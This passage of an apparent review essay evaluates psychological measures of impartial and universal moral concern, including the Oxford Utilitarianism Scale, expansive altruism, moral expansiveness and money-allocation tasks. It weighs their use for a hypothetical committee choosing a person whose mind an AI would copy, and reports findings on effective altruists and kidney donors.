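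All five statements are about what morality demands, and people may not do what they believe they should. Kahane and colleagues report that Singer took the test when it came out and scored predictably high. Mihailov recalls that Singer spent a considerable amount of money on nurses for his mother when she developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and said that perhaps "it is different when it's your mother". People may also do more than they believe they must. Someone who has given a kidney to a stranger may see it as a gift that nobody had a right to expect, and would then disagree with the kidney statement.

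*Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others* (2025) examines whether people who endorse the principle spread their concern more evenly across relationships. According to its title, they do. This is encouraging, but "more uniform" compares people with one another, so someone may be more even-handed than her neighbours and still heavily favour her own children.

### Whether Kantians would score high too

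Mihailov first objects to the scale's name, arguing that the impartial beneficence score does not pick out utilitarians because a follower of Kant has her own reasons to agree with the statements. Kant wrote that a friend of humanity "takes an effective interest in the well-being of all human beings", and that one must set aside comforts and luxuries that oppress others. Mihailov also thinks that Singer's argument, which moves from a duty to save a drowning child to a duty to help a distant one, doesn't depend on utilitarianism, because a Kantian can also object to treating the two children differently.

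He then argues that the statements about the leg, the kidney and money make duties out of acts that most people consider admirable but optional. He adds that only one statement is about impartiality, and that none requires people to produce the greatest possible total welfare, the requirement that separates utilitarians from other demanding moralists.

Kahane and colleagues anticipated part of this in a footnote. They grant that Kantian ethics and some forms of Christian and Buddhist ethics are radically impartial, but add that these views don't express their impartiality as a goal of maximising everyone's well-being. Mihailov answers that their five impartial beneficence statements don't express that goal either. He seems largely right to me, though the statement about money hints at it by mentioning effective help and great benefit.

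The self-described Kantians had the lowest scores of all the philosophers, which looks like a better reply, but there were only four of them. Of the 81 philosophers, 22 chose some form of deontology (an ethics of duties and constraints), and 18 of those chose a form other than Kant's. Mihailov objects that "Kantian" can mean almost anything on a self-report form, that the team had recruited opponents of utilitarianism from conservative institutes, and that anyone who has just read four statements in favour of torture and the like may become suspicious of the other five. He also thinks the statement about failing to help lowers Kantians' scores for a reason unrelated to impartiality.

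Another difficulty, which Mihailov doesn't discuss, is that Kant condemned giving away even a tooth for transplantation as a partial murder of oneself in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, so he would presumably have given the kidney statement a 1. Modern Kantians need not agree with him. Mihailov proposes a fair test, which is to ask experts on Kant how easily they could justify each of the five statements, without showing them the four about harm.

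Whether high scorers are utilitarians hardly matters when choosing whose mind an AI should copy. A committee might even be glad to find some Kantians among them, since Kant forbids using people merely as a means. Mihailov's recommendations for repairing the score are more useful to the committee than the dispute about its name. He recommends adding more statements about impartial concern, and statements that make respondents choose between an impartial reason and a reason for favouring someone close to them. The discarded statement about saving three strangers' children comes close to doing this.

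### Comparing scores between languages

A search for templates might well draw candidates from many countries. Oshiro and colleagues examined the answers of about 18,000 people who had filled in the scale in 15 languages, including English, as part of an international study of moral reasoning. Translators had put each new version into the target language and a second group had translated it back, to expose changes in meaning. (Oshiro and colleagues also removed careless respondents, such as those who claimed to have been to the Moon three times.)

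Researchers can compare the average scores of two language groups only if the statements work the same way in both. The statements should fall into the same two sets, and each should be about as closely related to the underlying view in one language as in the other. People who hold the same view should also give the same answers on average, whichever language they speak. If Chinese speakers find the kidney statement more shocking than English speakers who care just as much about strangers, their scores will be lower even though they are no more partial.

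The statements fell into the same pattern as in English in only six of the 14 translations: French, Italian, Russian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish. All but the Russian also had similar loadings. But no translation passed the test of whether people with the same view give the same answers in it as in English. Oshiro and colleagues advise against comparing the other eight versions (Chinese, German, Greek, Hungarian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian and Serbian) with the original at all.

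This matters much more in some languages than in others. The kidney and money statements worked very differently in Chinese and Russian. The researchers estimate that such differences alone would shift the average total on the five beneficence statements by about 5 points for Chinese speakers and 3.5 for Russian speakers. On the seven-point score, those shifts are 1.0 and 0.7, which are large compared with the SD of 1.2 in the original American sample. For French and Spanish speakers, the estimated shift is less than 0.2, which may be small enough to ignore. The French, Slovak and Spanish versions also appeared to be comparable with one another.

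The analysis also casts doubt on the English original. Among 6,325 people who answered in American English, the comparative fit index was .92, below the .95 that Kahane and colleagues had required. The Hungarian version had the lowest index, at .77. Reliability was mostly between .5 and .7 across the languages, which is low for choosing one person out of many.

Oshiro and colleagues had to leave open whether the scale works equivalently across Spanish-speaking countries, because they grouped people by language and their Spanish speakers came from eight countries. *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale: Psychometric Properties of a Spanish Adaptation* (2025) later covered 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia, and reports that the scale worked equivalently in all three. The Chinese version used in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* had a respectable reliability of .79 for impartial beneficence,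 but it has six answer options instead of seven, so its averages can't be compared with the others without conversion.

*The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale: Psychometric properties of a French adaptation* gives an average impartial beneficence score of 4.10 for the French sample, compared with 3.65 and 3.75 for the two American samples. The French respondents may be more impartial, but the difference may also be because different sorts of people volunteered, or because some of the sentences were easier to agree with in French.

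A committee could compare each candidate only with other speakers of the same language and choose those who score furthest above that group's average. This would remove the effect of a badly translated sentence on the average, but it would also remove any real difference between the populations. A candidate from a very partial society could then be chosen over a more impartial one from a society where impartial people are common.

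## Expansive altruism, moral expansiveness and other measures of wide concern

The impartial beneficence score depends heavily on whether people believe in extreme sacrifices and little on whether they treat others evenly. Psychologists and economists have built other measures of wide concern, and some are better for choosing a template. They measure different things, though, so a candidate can rank near the top on one and near the bottom on another.

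### A milder questionnaire

Researchers developed the expansive altruism scale while studying why some people like effective altruism as soon as they hear of it and others are much less keen. They considered using the Oxford scale but thought its items were too extreme. In their view, an effective altruist can give 10% of her income or choose a useful career she enjoys, and doesn't have to give away a kidney. She can also put her loved ones first, they thought, as long as distant people count too. They expected people to find this moderate kind of altruism easier to keep up.

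A committee has a similar reason to prefer milder items, because the Oxford statement about equal care counts against anyone who loves their family most.

The researchers wrote a long list of statements, had Americans on an online marketplace rate them, and looked for factors in the ratings. Statements about giving things up turned out to belong with statements about animals, distant people and future generations. The researchers named the common trait expansive altruism, meaning a willingness to spend one's own time or money on others, including distant ones who stir little emotion. They settled on six statements, which in paraphrase are:

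1. Once my family and I have the basics, I want to put a good deal of my money or time into making the world better.
2. I would give up a lot to help needy strangers whom I will never meet.
3. People in rich countries should give away a substantial share of their income.
4. I would change career if that allowed me to improve the lives of people in need.
5. We should put a lot of weight on the well-being of people thousands of years from now, even compared with people alive today.
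6. Morally, the suffering of all beings matters about equally, whatever their species.

Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. Among 259 US respondents, the mean was 4.4 and the SD 1.1. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how well the six answers agree with one another, was .80. For most language versions of the Oxford scale, it was only .5 to .7.

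The researchers also recruited 226 effective altruists through social media, and they averaged 5.6. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical effective altruist scored higher than about six in seven of the US respondents. Some of that difference may come from years in the movement, since people who often discuss such statements may come to agree with them. Students scored closer to the general public. The 96 New York University undergraduates, recruited through the business school, averaged 4.1, and 27 Stanford first-years on a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" averaged 4.2.

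Expansive altruism correlated at .62 with the impartial beneficence score, so the two overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable. It correlated at .48 with empathic concern, a questionnaire measure of tender feelings towards people in trouble. This counts against the idea that people who care about distant strangers are cold, although people who like to think of themselves as kind might agree with both sets of statements. Expansive altruism correlated at .34 with how much people donated in a task where they could have kept the money. Respondents two SDs above average on the scale would therefore donate about 0.7 SDs more than average.

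None of the six statements involves a choice between family and strangers, and the first explicitly allows putting family first. A candidate therefore doesn't score lower for loving her children most, but the score also can't reveal nepotism. A minister who gives a third of his salary to malaria charities and makes his son an ambassador could honestly answer 7 to all six statements.

The statement about species has a smaller fault. Someone who thinks a fish suffers much less than a person might disagree with it, even if she counts equal amounts of suffering equally. The researchers have suggested a version that specifies "a given amount of suffering", but they have not tested it.

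### Effectiveness-focus

Many people want to help distant strangers but have no interest in effective altruism. The researchers found that a second trait, effectiveness-focus, helps explain this. It is a readiness to choose the option that does the most good per unit of resource, even when that choice feels wrong.

To measure it, the researchers asked respondents to imagine that they wanted to do good with limited time or money, that every option would do some good, and that the stakes were high. Respondents then rated six statements, including that helping one person is less valuable than helping two people to the same extent, that we should follow evidence and reason even if we emotionally prefer another option, and that we should usually help a larger group over a smaller one even if it seems unfair. The researchers chose uncomfortable statements because a large majority of people agree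 that effectiveness matters until they see what they would have to give up for it.

Among 275 US respondents, the mean was again 4.4, with an SD of 1.1 and an alpha of .83. Effectiveness-focus correlated with expansive altruism at only .23, so people two SDs above average in expansive altruism will on average be less than half an SD above average in effectiveness-focus. Only 14% of the US respondents averaged 5 or more on both scales, compared with 81% of the effective altruists.

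The two traits predicted different behavior in the giving tasks. Expansive altruism predicted how much people gave away (.34), while effectiveness-focus barely did (.09). When respondents could help either one identifiable victim or several victims described only by a statistic, effectiveness-focus predicted choosing the statistical victims (.29), but expansive altruism did not (−.05). Expansive altruism also did not predict whether people would pass over one group to help more people in another.

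A person can score very high on expansive altruism and still spend everything on the child whose photograph she has seen, which limits the measure's use for choosing a template. Favouring whoever is visible is partiality towards the emotionally near, and a mind in charge of a whole society's resources would face this temptation daily. A committee might therefore want some effectiveness-focus as well. But effectiveness-focus also goes with a somewhat greater acceptance of harm, and it is more worrying for a ruler than for a donor to agree that larger groups should usually win "even if it seems unfair".

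### Doubts about the items

At an intermediate stage, the researchers dropped any statements that failed to predict other answers, such as agreement with effective altruism, interest in learning more about it, and willingness to change career to do more good. A reader who commented on the results objected that statements belong in a scale because they express the trait, and that a statement may express the trait well but predict very little. For example, if a school chose the questions in a test of musical talent by how well they predicted who joined the orchestra, it might end up asking whether the child owns a violin, even though owning one is not a sign of talent.

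This procedure makes a scale seem to predict better than it does. One of the six altruism statements is about changing career, so the score's correlation of .49 with respondents' openness to changing career is unsurprising. The reader re-analysed the data and found signs that the scales predicted both interest in effective altruism and the giving tasks less well than reported. The reader suggested that a fairer test would be to check how well an independent measure of similar attitudes predicts the same outcomes.

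A committee using this score risks choosing people partly for their resemblance to effective altruists. Someone might weigh every living person equally but doubt that we can know what people will need in thousands of years. That doubt would lower her score on the fifth statement, though it has nothing to do with favouritism.

The same reader asked whether the scale measures a belief that one ought to care about distant others or a desire to help them. Three of the six statements (the first, second and fourth) are about what the respondent wants or would do, and the other three are about what people should do or what matters morally. Someone who fully agrees with the three moral statements but would do nothing about them scores 4.0, only a little below average.

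A brain emulation would presumably act on its desires as well as its principles, so a committee would care most about the three statements of intent. It could score them separately, but the result would be less reliable, since halving a scale with a reliability of .80 normally lowers its reliability to about .67. The statements of intent are also only people's predictions about themselves, and the researchers warn that candidates in a competition could easily game the whole scale.

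### Circles of concern

Another approach is to find out which beings a person cares about, without mentioning principles at all. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, gave people a list of 30 entities to place in four regions:

- the inner circle, for those whose welfare the respondent feels obliged to ensure and personally responsible for (3 points each);
- the outer circle, for those who deserve moderate concern but create a much weaker sense of obligation (2 points);
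- the fringes, for those who deserve minimal concern and create no obligation (1 point);
- outside the boundary, for those about whom moral concern would be extreme or nonsensical (0 points).

Total scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale run from 0 to 90. They combine how many kinds of entity a person cares about (breadth) with how much she cares about each (depth).

The entities come in ten categories of three, so each category can score up to 9 points. In the first study, 117 Americans gave an average of 8.9 to family and friends, 6.4 to a fellow citizen, a neighbour and a co-worker, and 4.5 to a foreigner, a political opponent and someone of another religion. Chimpanzees, dolphins and cows got 3.9, and chickens, fish and bees got 2.6. A redwood, an apple tree and a rose bush got 2.5, and murderers, terrorists and child molesters came last with 1.1.

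The average total was 44.2 (SD = 12.3), and internal consistency was excellent (alpha = .92). The average is less dependable, because 119 people from the same online marketplace averaged 54.1 in the second study. A candidate who scored 50 would be above the first sample's average but below the second's.

A person can have a high total without giving others equal weight. A mother who places both her daughter and a foreigner in the inner circle gets the same score whether she values them equally or values her daughter a thousand times as much. A respondent who put all 30 entities on the fringes would be treating them equally but would score 30, more than one SD below the first study's average.

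The total also mixes concern for people with concern for nature. Someone who placed every being that can feel in the inner circle and left out plants and landscapes would score 72. A hermit might put his family and friends, all the animals and plants, a coral reef, an old-growth forest and the Grand Canyon in the inner circle, and leave every other human being outside. He would score 45, slightly more than the average American in the first study. Crimston and colleagues recognise that people can be expansive in different ways, and that some might care more about the environment than about outsiders. A committee should therefore read the individual placements, which would show that the hermit had left out most people.

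The scores do predict some other answers. In the second study, they correlated at .42 with giving priority to people abroad, for example by rating medicines for poor foreigners as more important than the best hospitals at home. In the third, 289 respondents imagined a dictator who was about to destroy various groups, ranging from people in their home town to ants, and said how many members of each group would have to be at risk before they would die in its place. Scores correlated at .25 with overall willingness to die. The instructions for sorting the entities had mentioned sacrifice, which may have raised the correlation, but it was about the same in the next two studies (.27 and .23), after the researchers removed the word.

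One study included a real action. Psychology students in Australia sorted the entities in a laboratory and then had the chance to write in support of legal personhood for Tommy, a chimpanzee, for no extra course credit. Among the 89 whose data the researchers used, high scorers were more likely to write (.29). The handout described the campaign as "an important cause that has motivated the current research", so some students may have written to please the experimenter. Writing a few lines is also a small sacrifice compared with those a committee would want to know about.

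### Identifying with all humanity

The psychologists Alfred Adler and Abraham Maslow believed that fully mature people care deeply for all humanity. McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012), in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*, turned this idea into the Identification With All Humanity Scale. Respondents answer its nine questions separately for people in their community, Americans, and all humans everywhere. In one question, they rate from 1 to 5 how much they identify with each group, in the sense of feeling part of it, loving it and being concerned for it.

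According to *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct*, a later review, studies of people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust suggest that a sense of belonging to one human family was the main thing they shared. The rescuers described this feeling in their own words and had not taken the questionnaire, so their example supports the idea behind the scale more than the validity of its scores.

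Since each question covers three groups, the answers can be used to measure both how close a person feels to humanity and how even-handed they are across the groups. Suppose Carla averages 5 for her community, 5 for Americans and 4 for all humans, while David averages 3 for each. A committee would choose Carla if it looked only at the ratings for all humans, but David if it looked at the gaps between groups. Even the gaps are an incomplete measure of even-handedness, because the questions leave out family and animals.

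Researchers disagree about whether the nine questions measure one thing. McFarland and colleagues proposed a single factor, but Reysen and Hackett (2016), in *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, found two factors in each of three samples, one of which included items about behaviour. If there are two factors, people with the same total score may differ on them in ways that matter.

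The study with the imaginary dictator also included this scale. Identification with all humanity correlated at .39 with moral expansiveness. It better predicted willingness to die for people in Africa (.32, against .24 for moral expansiveness) and for prisoners (.29 against .20), but it barely predicted willingness to die for ants or coral reefs. If a committee worries mainly about how a copied mind would treat human beings, the nine-question identification scale may serve at least as well as the 30-entity moral expansiveness scale.

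### Dividing money between a friend and a stranger

All the measures so far let a respondent be generous to everyone at once. The economists Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021) ruled this out in *Moral Universalism* by having Americans divide an imaginary $100 between a member of one of their own groups and a randomly selected stranger. Respondents couldn't keep any of the money, and they had to assume that both people had the same income and would never learn who had sent it.

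Moral universalism, in this research, is the extent to which a person shows strangers the same altruism and trust as members of her own groups. It doesn't depend on how altruistic she is overall, so someone who would give a stranger and a colleague a dollar each is as universalist as someone who would give them a thousand dollars each.

Each respondent made 16 such decisions. Ten were between a random American and an American who shared something with the respondent, such as a neighbour, a colleague, or someone of the same religion, race or political views. One was between a random American and a random person from anywhere in the world. The other five were between a random person from anywhere and someone, also from anywhere, who shared the respondent's language, religion, ethnic background, values or occupation. Respondents then divided 100 "trust points" between the people in each of the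 same pairs to show whom they trusted more.

The division can be turned into a weight. If, as before, each doubling of a person's money does the same amount of good, shares are proportional to weights, which gives

share of the group member = *w* / (*w* + *s*),

where *w* is the weight she gives to the group member's welfare and *s* the weight she gives to the stranger's. Equal weights produce an equal split, and a respondent who hands over everything to the group member gives the stranger no weight. Across the 6,591 Americans in the survey, the group member received about $62 on average, which implies a weight of 62/38, or about 1.6 times the stranger's.

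That sounds low compared with the favouritism of real life, partly because Enke and colleagues left out close family and close friends. They did so because people in a pilot study hardly differed in how much they favoured those groups. This makes a template with no favourites look harder to find, since people may vary much less in their strongest attachments than in how they treat neighbours and colleagues.

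For other groups, people do have a general tendency. Differences between respondents explained 31% of the variation in their 32 decisions, while differences between the groups explained only 8%. But another 36% came from particular people's attitudes to particular groups. Someone may be entirely fair between races but quite unfair between political parties, so a committee should choose the groups in its questions carefully. Three questions are enough for a rough ranking, because a three-question version correlated at .94 with the full measure of altruism.

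To test whether decisions about imaginary money predict decisions about real money, the economists had 273 online workers make both kinds, a week apart, for five of the groups. The correlation was .50 after correction for measurement error. Another 79 people made the decisions twice with real money, and their two sets of answers correlated at .45. Imaginary money therefore seems to work as well as real money. But .45 is low for the same people making the same decisions a week later, especially after a correction for error. The sample was small, but such low stability over a week is a concern for a committee that wants a trait to last for centuries.

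People's reported donations fit the definition. Those with higher universalism reported giving less to local churches and community organisations and more to global charities, while their total giving was, if anything, slightly lower. The task identifies people who spread their help widely, but they may not give much overall.

### The same task in 60 countries

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, included a shorter version of the task in an opinion poll of 63,788 people in 60 countries, which together hold 85% of the world's population. Respondents divided an imaginary $1,000, converted into local currency and adjusted to local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living. In the first two decisions, they divided the money between a stranger from their own country and someone closer, such as a relative, a friend or a person of the same religion. They then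 divided it between a stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world. The score is the percentage given to the more distant person, with the domestic and foreign parts counting equally.

The average was 37, and country averages ranged from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. Richer countries scored slightly lower than poorer ones. But a person's country explained only 8.4% of the variation between individuals, so a committee could expect to find even-handed people almost anywhere.

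The task might identify too many people as impartial. Roughly a quarter of respondents divided the money equally every time, and their scores cannot be used to rank them among themselves. Someone who would give a foreigner the same weight as a compatriot even if it required an enormous sacrifice gets the same score as someone who finds equal shares a convenient rule.

Scores above 50 are even less helpful. In 11% of decisions, respondents gave the larger share to the more distant person. Among these respondents, those who gave the most to strangers in the task were the least likely to have helped a stranger in the past month. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many had confused the two recipients, or that interviewers had recorded the answers the wrong way round, so they reversed the answers of 4,328 people. A committee that selected by highest raw score would have shortlisted mostly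 people whose answers were mistakes.

Among everyone else, the score only weakly predicted helping strangers. A person who scored 50 was six percentage points more likely than one who scored 0 to report having helped a stranger in the past month.

Half of the respondents were told to divide the money as they thought morally right. They gave the closer person only 0.6 percentage points less than the others did. Apparently many people who favour those close to them believe they ought to. A copied mind may be harder to talk out of its favouritism if it sees this as a duty rather than a weakness.

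### Problems with the wording

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, argue that the original American instructions don't fully exclude economic considerations. Respondents had to assume that both recipients had the same income, but the same income buys far more in Ethiopia than in the United States. Few Ugandans earn as much as a typical American, so respondents may have pictured a Canadian or a French person instead. Equal incomes don't imply equal savings or property either. An income of $20,000 a year is near the bottom in America but near the top in Uganda, which might make the American seem needier. The worldwide poll avoids much of this by specifying that both recipients have the same standard of living.

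Their last objection, that a "random stranger" may belong to the respondent's own group, also applies to the poll. About 70% of Americans are Christian, so a Christian who chooses between a fellow Christian and a random American is probably choosing between two Christians. Suppose she gives Christians four times the weight of other people. She would give a Christian 80% of the money if the other person were certainly not Christian. If the other person were a random American, she would give the Christian only about 56%, and her answer would look almost impartial. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne suggest specifying that the stranger is outside the group, though they accept that better wording might leave past results unchanged.

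People may also divide public money differently from their own. The best candidate for a template would be more impartial with public power than in private life, as a good judge is. *Universalism Across Private and Collective Allocation Channels* (Athias and Ventelou, 2025) found the opposite pattern in a representative French sample, where people gave up to 10% less to outsiders through state transfers and public services than through personal gifts. They may think that a state owes more to its own citizens, which is a defensible view of the French state but would be dangerous in a mind responsible for everyone. A committee could ask its candidates to divide both kinds of money and look for those who are more impartial with public money.

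### One candidate, two rankings

Leila, an imaginary nurse, gives away much of her salary and would happily move abroad to work in a poorer country. She answers 7, 7, 6, 7, 5 and 6 to the expansive altruism statements and scores 6.3, about 1.7 SDs above the US average. In the worldwide version of the allocation task, she gives her brother all $1,000 and a stranger nothing. She gives a friend $900 and a stranger $100, and divides the money equally between a compatriot and a foreigner. Her domestic score is 5, the average of 0 and 10, and her foreign score is 50. Her overall score of 27.5 is well below the world average of 37.

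Martin, also imaginary, is a civil servant who divides the money equally every time and scores 50, higher than about two thirds of respondents. But he doesn't want to give up anything for anyone, and he averages 2.0 on expansive altruism, more than two SDs below the US average.

A committee would choose Leila if it used only the questionnaire and Martin if it used only the allocation task. Leila loses points in the task for favouring two people, but this would take little from the rest of the world if she divided its resources in proportion to her weights. She does as well as Martin on the question about foreigners, where a bias could seriously harm billions of people. The foreign score is therefore more useful to the committee than the overall score, and it cannot be inferred from the domestic score because the two correlate at only .32. The task never gave Martin the option of keeping the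 money, so his equal splits do not show how much he would leave for other people if he could keep it.

In the table, breadth is how many kinds of beings a measure covers, and equality of weight is whether it compares the concern a person gives to different beings. Self-sacrifice means giving up something of one's own. A measure involves choice if the respondent must favour one party at another's expense or not at all.

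| Measure | Breadth | Equality of weight | Self-sacrifice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial beneficence (Oxford scale) | All humans | One statement of five | Yes, often extreme | No |
| Expansive altruism | Distant and future people, all species | Mainly between species | Yes, moderate | No |
| Effectiveness-focus | No | Partly: larger groups count for more | No | No, only opinions about choices |
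| Moral Expansiveness Scale | Yes: 30 entities, including plants and places | Only from gaps between placements | Only as a sense of obligation | No |
| Identification With All Humanity | All humans | Only if one compares the three groups | No | No |
| Universalism allocation task | From relatives or neighbours to strangers anywhere; no animals | Yes | No | Yes, usually with imaginary money |

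## What people who score high are like

If a committee chooses a person for an AI to copy because of one score, the AI will copy that person's other traits too. Psychologists have studied which traits go with impartial beneficence among ordinary people, and they have also given the questionnaires to people already known for unusual altruism. Among the general public, people who score high are usually a little warmer than others, but they don't enjoy hard thinking any more than others do. Effective altruists, who score higher still, enjoy hard thinking more than most people but are no warmer.

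### High scorers in the general public

The 282 Americans in the Oxford scale's second sample also filled out other questionnaires. Impartial beneficence correlated at .33 with both empathic concern and identification with all humanity. So people who endorse severe-sounding principles about kidneys and distant strangers are, on average, more tender-hearted than others. But if both scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people two standard deviations above average on impartial beneficence are below average in empathic concern.

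The score was almost unrelated to need for cognition (.06), which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. This is a little surprising, since philosophers such as Singer argue that reasoning widens people's concern for others. The questionnaire doesn't measure skill at thinking, which might still matter.

A high score does not rule out callousness either. Its correlation with a 16-item measure of psychopathic traits was only −.09, which could easily be chance. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) reports a clearer link with the same measure among 119 people. Each extra point on psychopathic traits went with a score about one point lower on impartial beneficence. But half of them had given a kidney to a stranger, and the donors differed from the others on both traits, which could produce a link by itself. A committee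 that wants to keep out psychopaths should test for psychopathy directly.

Religious people scored slightly higher on impartial beneficence (.15), perhaps because many religions teach love of one's neighbour and self-sacrifice. Age and education made no difference, and men and women scored about the same. Democrats averaged 3.77 and Republicans 3.32, a little over a third of an SD apart. This difference would have a larger effect at a high cutoff. If scores in both parties follow a bell curve, a committee that required a score of 6 would admit about 3.4% of Democrats and 1.4% of Republicans, so its shortlist might look politically biased even if it never asked candidates about politics.

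### A survey of effective altruists and organ donors

Most of what we know about effective altruists' scores comes from a single survey, reported in two papers. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) covers what the respondents value, and *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers how they feel and reason. Because the same people answered both sets of questions, the second paper is not an independent check on the first.

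The researchers compared 119 effective altruists, 65 extraordinary altruists and 176 controls from the general public. All the extraordinary altruists had given a kidney to a stranger, and eight had also given part of their liver or some bone marrow. The whole group came from a network that a university laboratory maintains, and the researchers had independent confirmation of their donations.

The researchers counted people as effective altruists if they said they were. They found them through the movement's online forum, Peter Singer's Twitter account and a chat channel run by Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. After removing obviously fraudulent answers, the researchers had 206 completed surveys. They then excluded 87 of these because the respondents had failed attention checks or shared an internet address with someone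 else. By comparison, they lost only one of the 66 donors. The open link and $15 reward may have attracted people who weren't effective altruists, and some of them may have passed the checks.

The controls resembled the two groups in nationality, gender and age. Most of the effective altruists were men and most of the donors were women, so some of the differences between the two groups may be differences between men and women. Law and colleagues chose not to adjust for gender, reasoning that it is correlated with membership of these groups in real life.

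Everyone answered only once, so we can't tell whether the movement attracts people with these traits or produces them. This matters when choosing whose mind to copy, because someone who became impartial because of her friends might stop being impartial among different friends.

The table shows how each group compared with the controls.

| | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial beneficence | Higher | Higher |
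| Expansive altruism | Higher | Higher |
| Effectiveness-focus | Higher | Lower |
| Total moral expansiveness | Higher | Higher |
| Concern for friends and family | Lower | No clear difference |
| Loyalty to family | Lower | No clear difference |
| Loyalty to one's group | No clear difference | Higher |
| Empathic concern | No clear difference | Higher |
| Recognising emotions in written statements | Lower | No clear difference |
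| Enjoyment of hard thinking | Higher | No clear difference |
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | Better | Worse |
| Choosing the more effective charity | More often | More often |
| Share of income given (controls: 3.7%) | 15.6% | 10.5% |

### Concern for strangers and for family

The effective altruists had the highest impartial beneficence scores of the three groups. This was almost certain to happen, because the Oxford statement about money one doesn't need is close to the movement's own doctrine. The scores confirm that the scale measures agreement with that doctrine, but they are weaker evidence that people who agree with it act on it.

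The donors' scores are more interesting because donors are grouped by something they did rather than something they believe. Amormino and colleagues had found the same difference between 61 donors and 58 similar controls. Each extra point on impartial beneficence was associated with 65% higher odds of being a donor. Amormino and Marsh also worked on the later survey, so some donors may have taken part in both studies.

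One of the five Oxford statements is about giving away a kidney. A donor who agrees with it two points more strongly than other people, and answers the rest as they do, scores 0.4 higher, or about a third of an SD. So part of the difference between donors' scores and other people's may only reflect the donors' opinion of donating a kidney.

The score is also of little use for finding people who would act as the donors did. Amormino and colleagues report that 473 people in the United States received a kidney from an anonymous living donor in 2021. If the 65% figure held for the whole population, someone who scored 6 would have about four and a half times the odds of donating of someone who scored 3, but those odds would still be close to zero.

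Participants sorted 30 kinds of entity into circles of concern, a measure of moral expansiveness. Both groups showed more concern than the controls for every category of people outside their friends and family, including foreigners, political opponents, murderers and terrorists. Both also showed more concern for animals such as chimpanzees and dolphins, and the effective altruists did so for chickens, fish and bees as well. Neither group differed from the controls in concern for plants and landscapes.

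The donors rated their friends and family about as high as the controls did, while the effective altruists rated theirs lower than both groups did. This is the clearest sign in the survey that some high scorers differ from other people in how they regard those closest to them, as well as strangers. But most people give friends and family nearly the maximum rating, so the measure would barely show it if some donors cared more about theirs than other people do.

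An effective altruist could also have several reasons for moving his mother out of the inner circle. He may not care much about her. He may love her dearly but believe that he owes her no more than he owes anyone else, and the instructions define the circles partly by obligation. Or he may know what an effective altruist is supposed to answer. A committee should worry if he doesn't care about her, but it may be looking for someone with his unusual view of obligation.

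People who pledge a tenth of their income resemble both groups in their breadth of concern. Matti Wilks, Jessica McCurdy and Paul Bloom studied members of Giving What We Can, and The NonProfit Times' *Revenue And Characteristics Of Donors With Empathy* summarises their results. The pledgers were more morally expansive than other people and scored higher on both parts of the Oxford scale. They may also be less inclined to want some social groups to dominate others, though the researchers called that result tentative. PsyPost's *people who pledge 10 of their income to charity* adds that the study did not measure income. Some of the differences may therefore reflect whether people can afford to give that much.

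### Loyalty and other conventional values

Law and colleagues predicted that both groups of altruists would value loyalty less than the controls did, but the two questionnaires they used gave conflicting results. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures loyalty in general, both groups scored lower, as predicted. The Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire measures loyalty to one's family and to one's group separately. On that questionnaire, the effective altruists valued family loyalty less than the others did, but the donors valued group loyalty the most.

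One explanation from Law and colleagues is that donors have an unusually wide idea of who belongs to their group, perhaps including everyone in need or all of humanity. If so, group loyalty and expansive altruism should be most strongly correlated among donors with the widest circles of concern. The difference was in that direction, but small enough to be due to chance. Alternatively, donors may hold all their commitments more strongly, including those to their town and country. That would be worse for the committee, which has more to fear from national loyalty than from family loyalty.

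In all three groups, people who valued group loyalty more tended to score higher on expansive altruism than people who valued it less but gave the same answers about family loyalty, deference, reciprocity and the other values on the questionnaire. Law and colleagues take this as evidence that loyalty to a group can support concern for outsiders. But people who care a great deal about their group often care a great deal about their family too, and family loyalty generally went with less impartial attitudes. Among the effective altruists, those who valued family loyalty more scored lower on expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus, and chose the more effective charity less often. The survey therefore doesn't show that loyal people are more impartial overall than disloyal people.

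In these results, family loyalty is the kind of favouritism that goes with low scores on measures of wide concern. Selecting for high scores could therefore remove this less dangerous kind and leave the more dangerous kind, favouritism towards compatriots, so the committee would still have to ask candidates directly how they would treat foreigners.

The effective altruists also placed less value than the controls on authority, purity, reciprocity, deference, heroism and property rights, while the donors differed from the controls only on purity. The effective altruists accept instrumental harm more readily too. Low regard for property and reciprocity may be harmless in a person who mainly gives away her own money. It is more troubling in a ruler, because her subjects would depend on her to respect their property and keep her agreements, even when breaking them would do more good.

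Both groups scored lower than the controls on fairness. The questionnaires' definition of fairness combines the idea that everyone should get an equal share with the idea that people should get what they have earned. Someone who would help a stranger without asking whether he deserves it might reject the second idea and so score lower on fairness. Law and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not yet tested it.

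The earlier study of donors, by Amormino and colleagues, found them more concerned than the controls about harm, but no different in loyalty, fairness or purity. Law and colleagues found no difference in concern about harm. The studies may disagree partly because Amormino and colleagues tested each value while holding the others constant, whereas Law and colleagues compared simple averages. With about 60 donors in each study, chance could explain much of the rest. The only difference both studies found was the donors' higher impartial beneficence score.

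### Empathy and reasoning

The effective altruists are fairly cool and analytical, but the donors are not. Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that empathy makes people partial, since we feel most for those near us or like us, and that impartial concern has to come from reasoning. If so, people who help distant strangers should be cool and analytical, so the donors count against this view.

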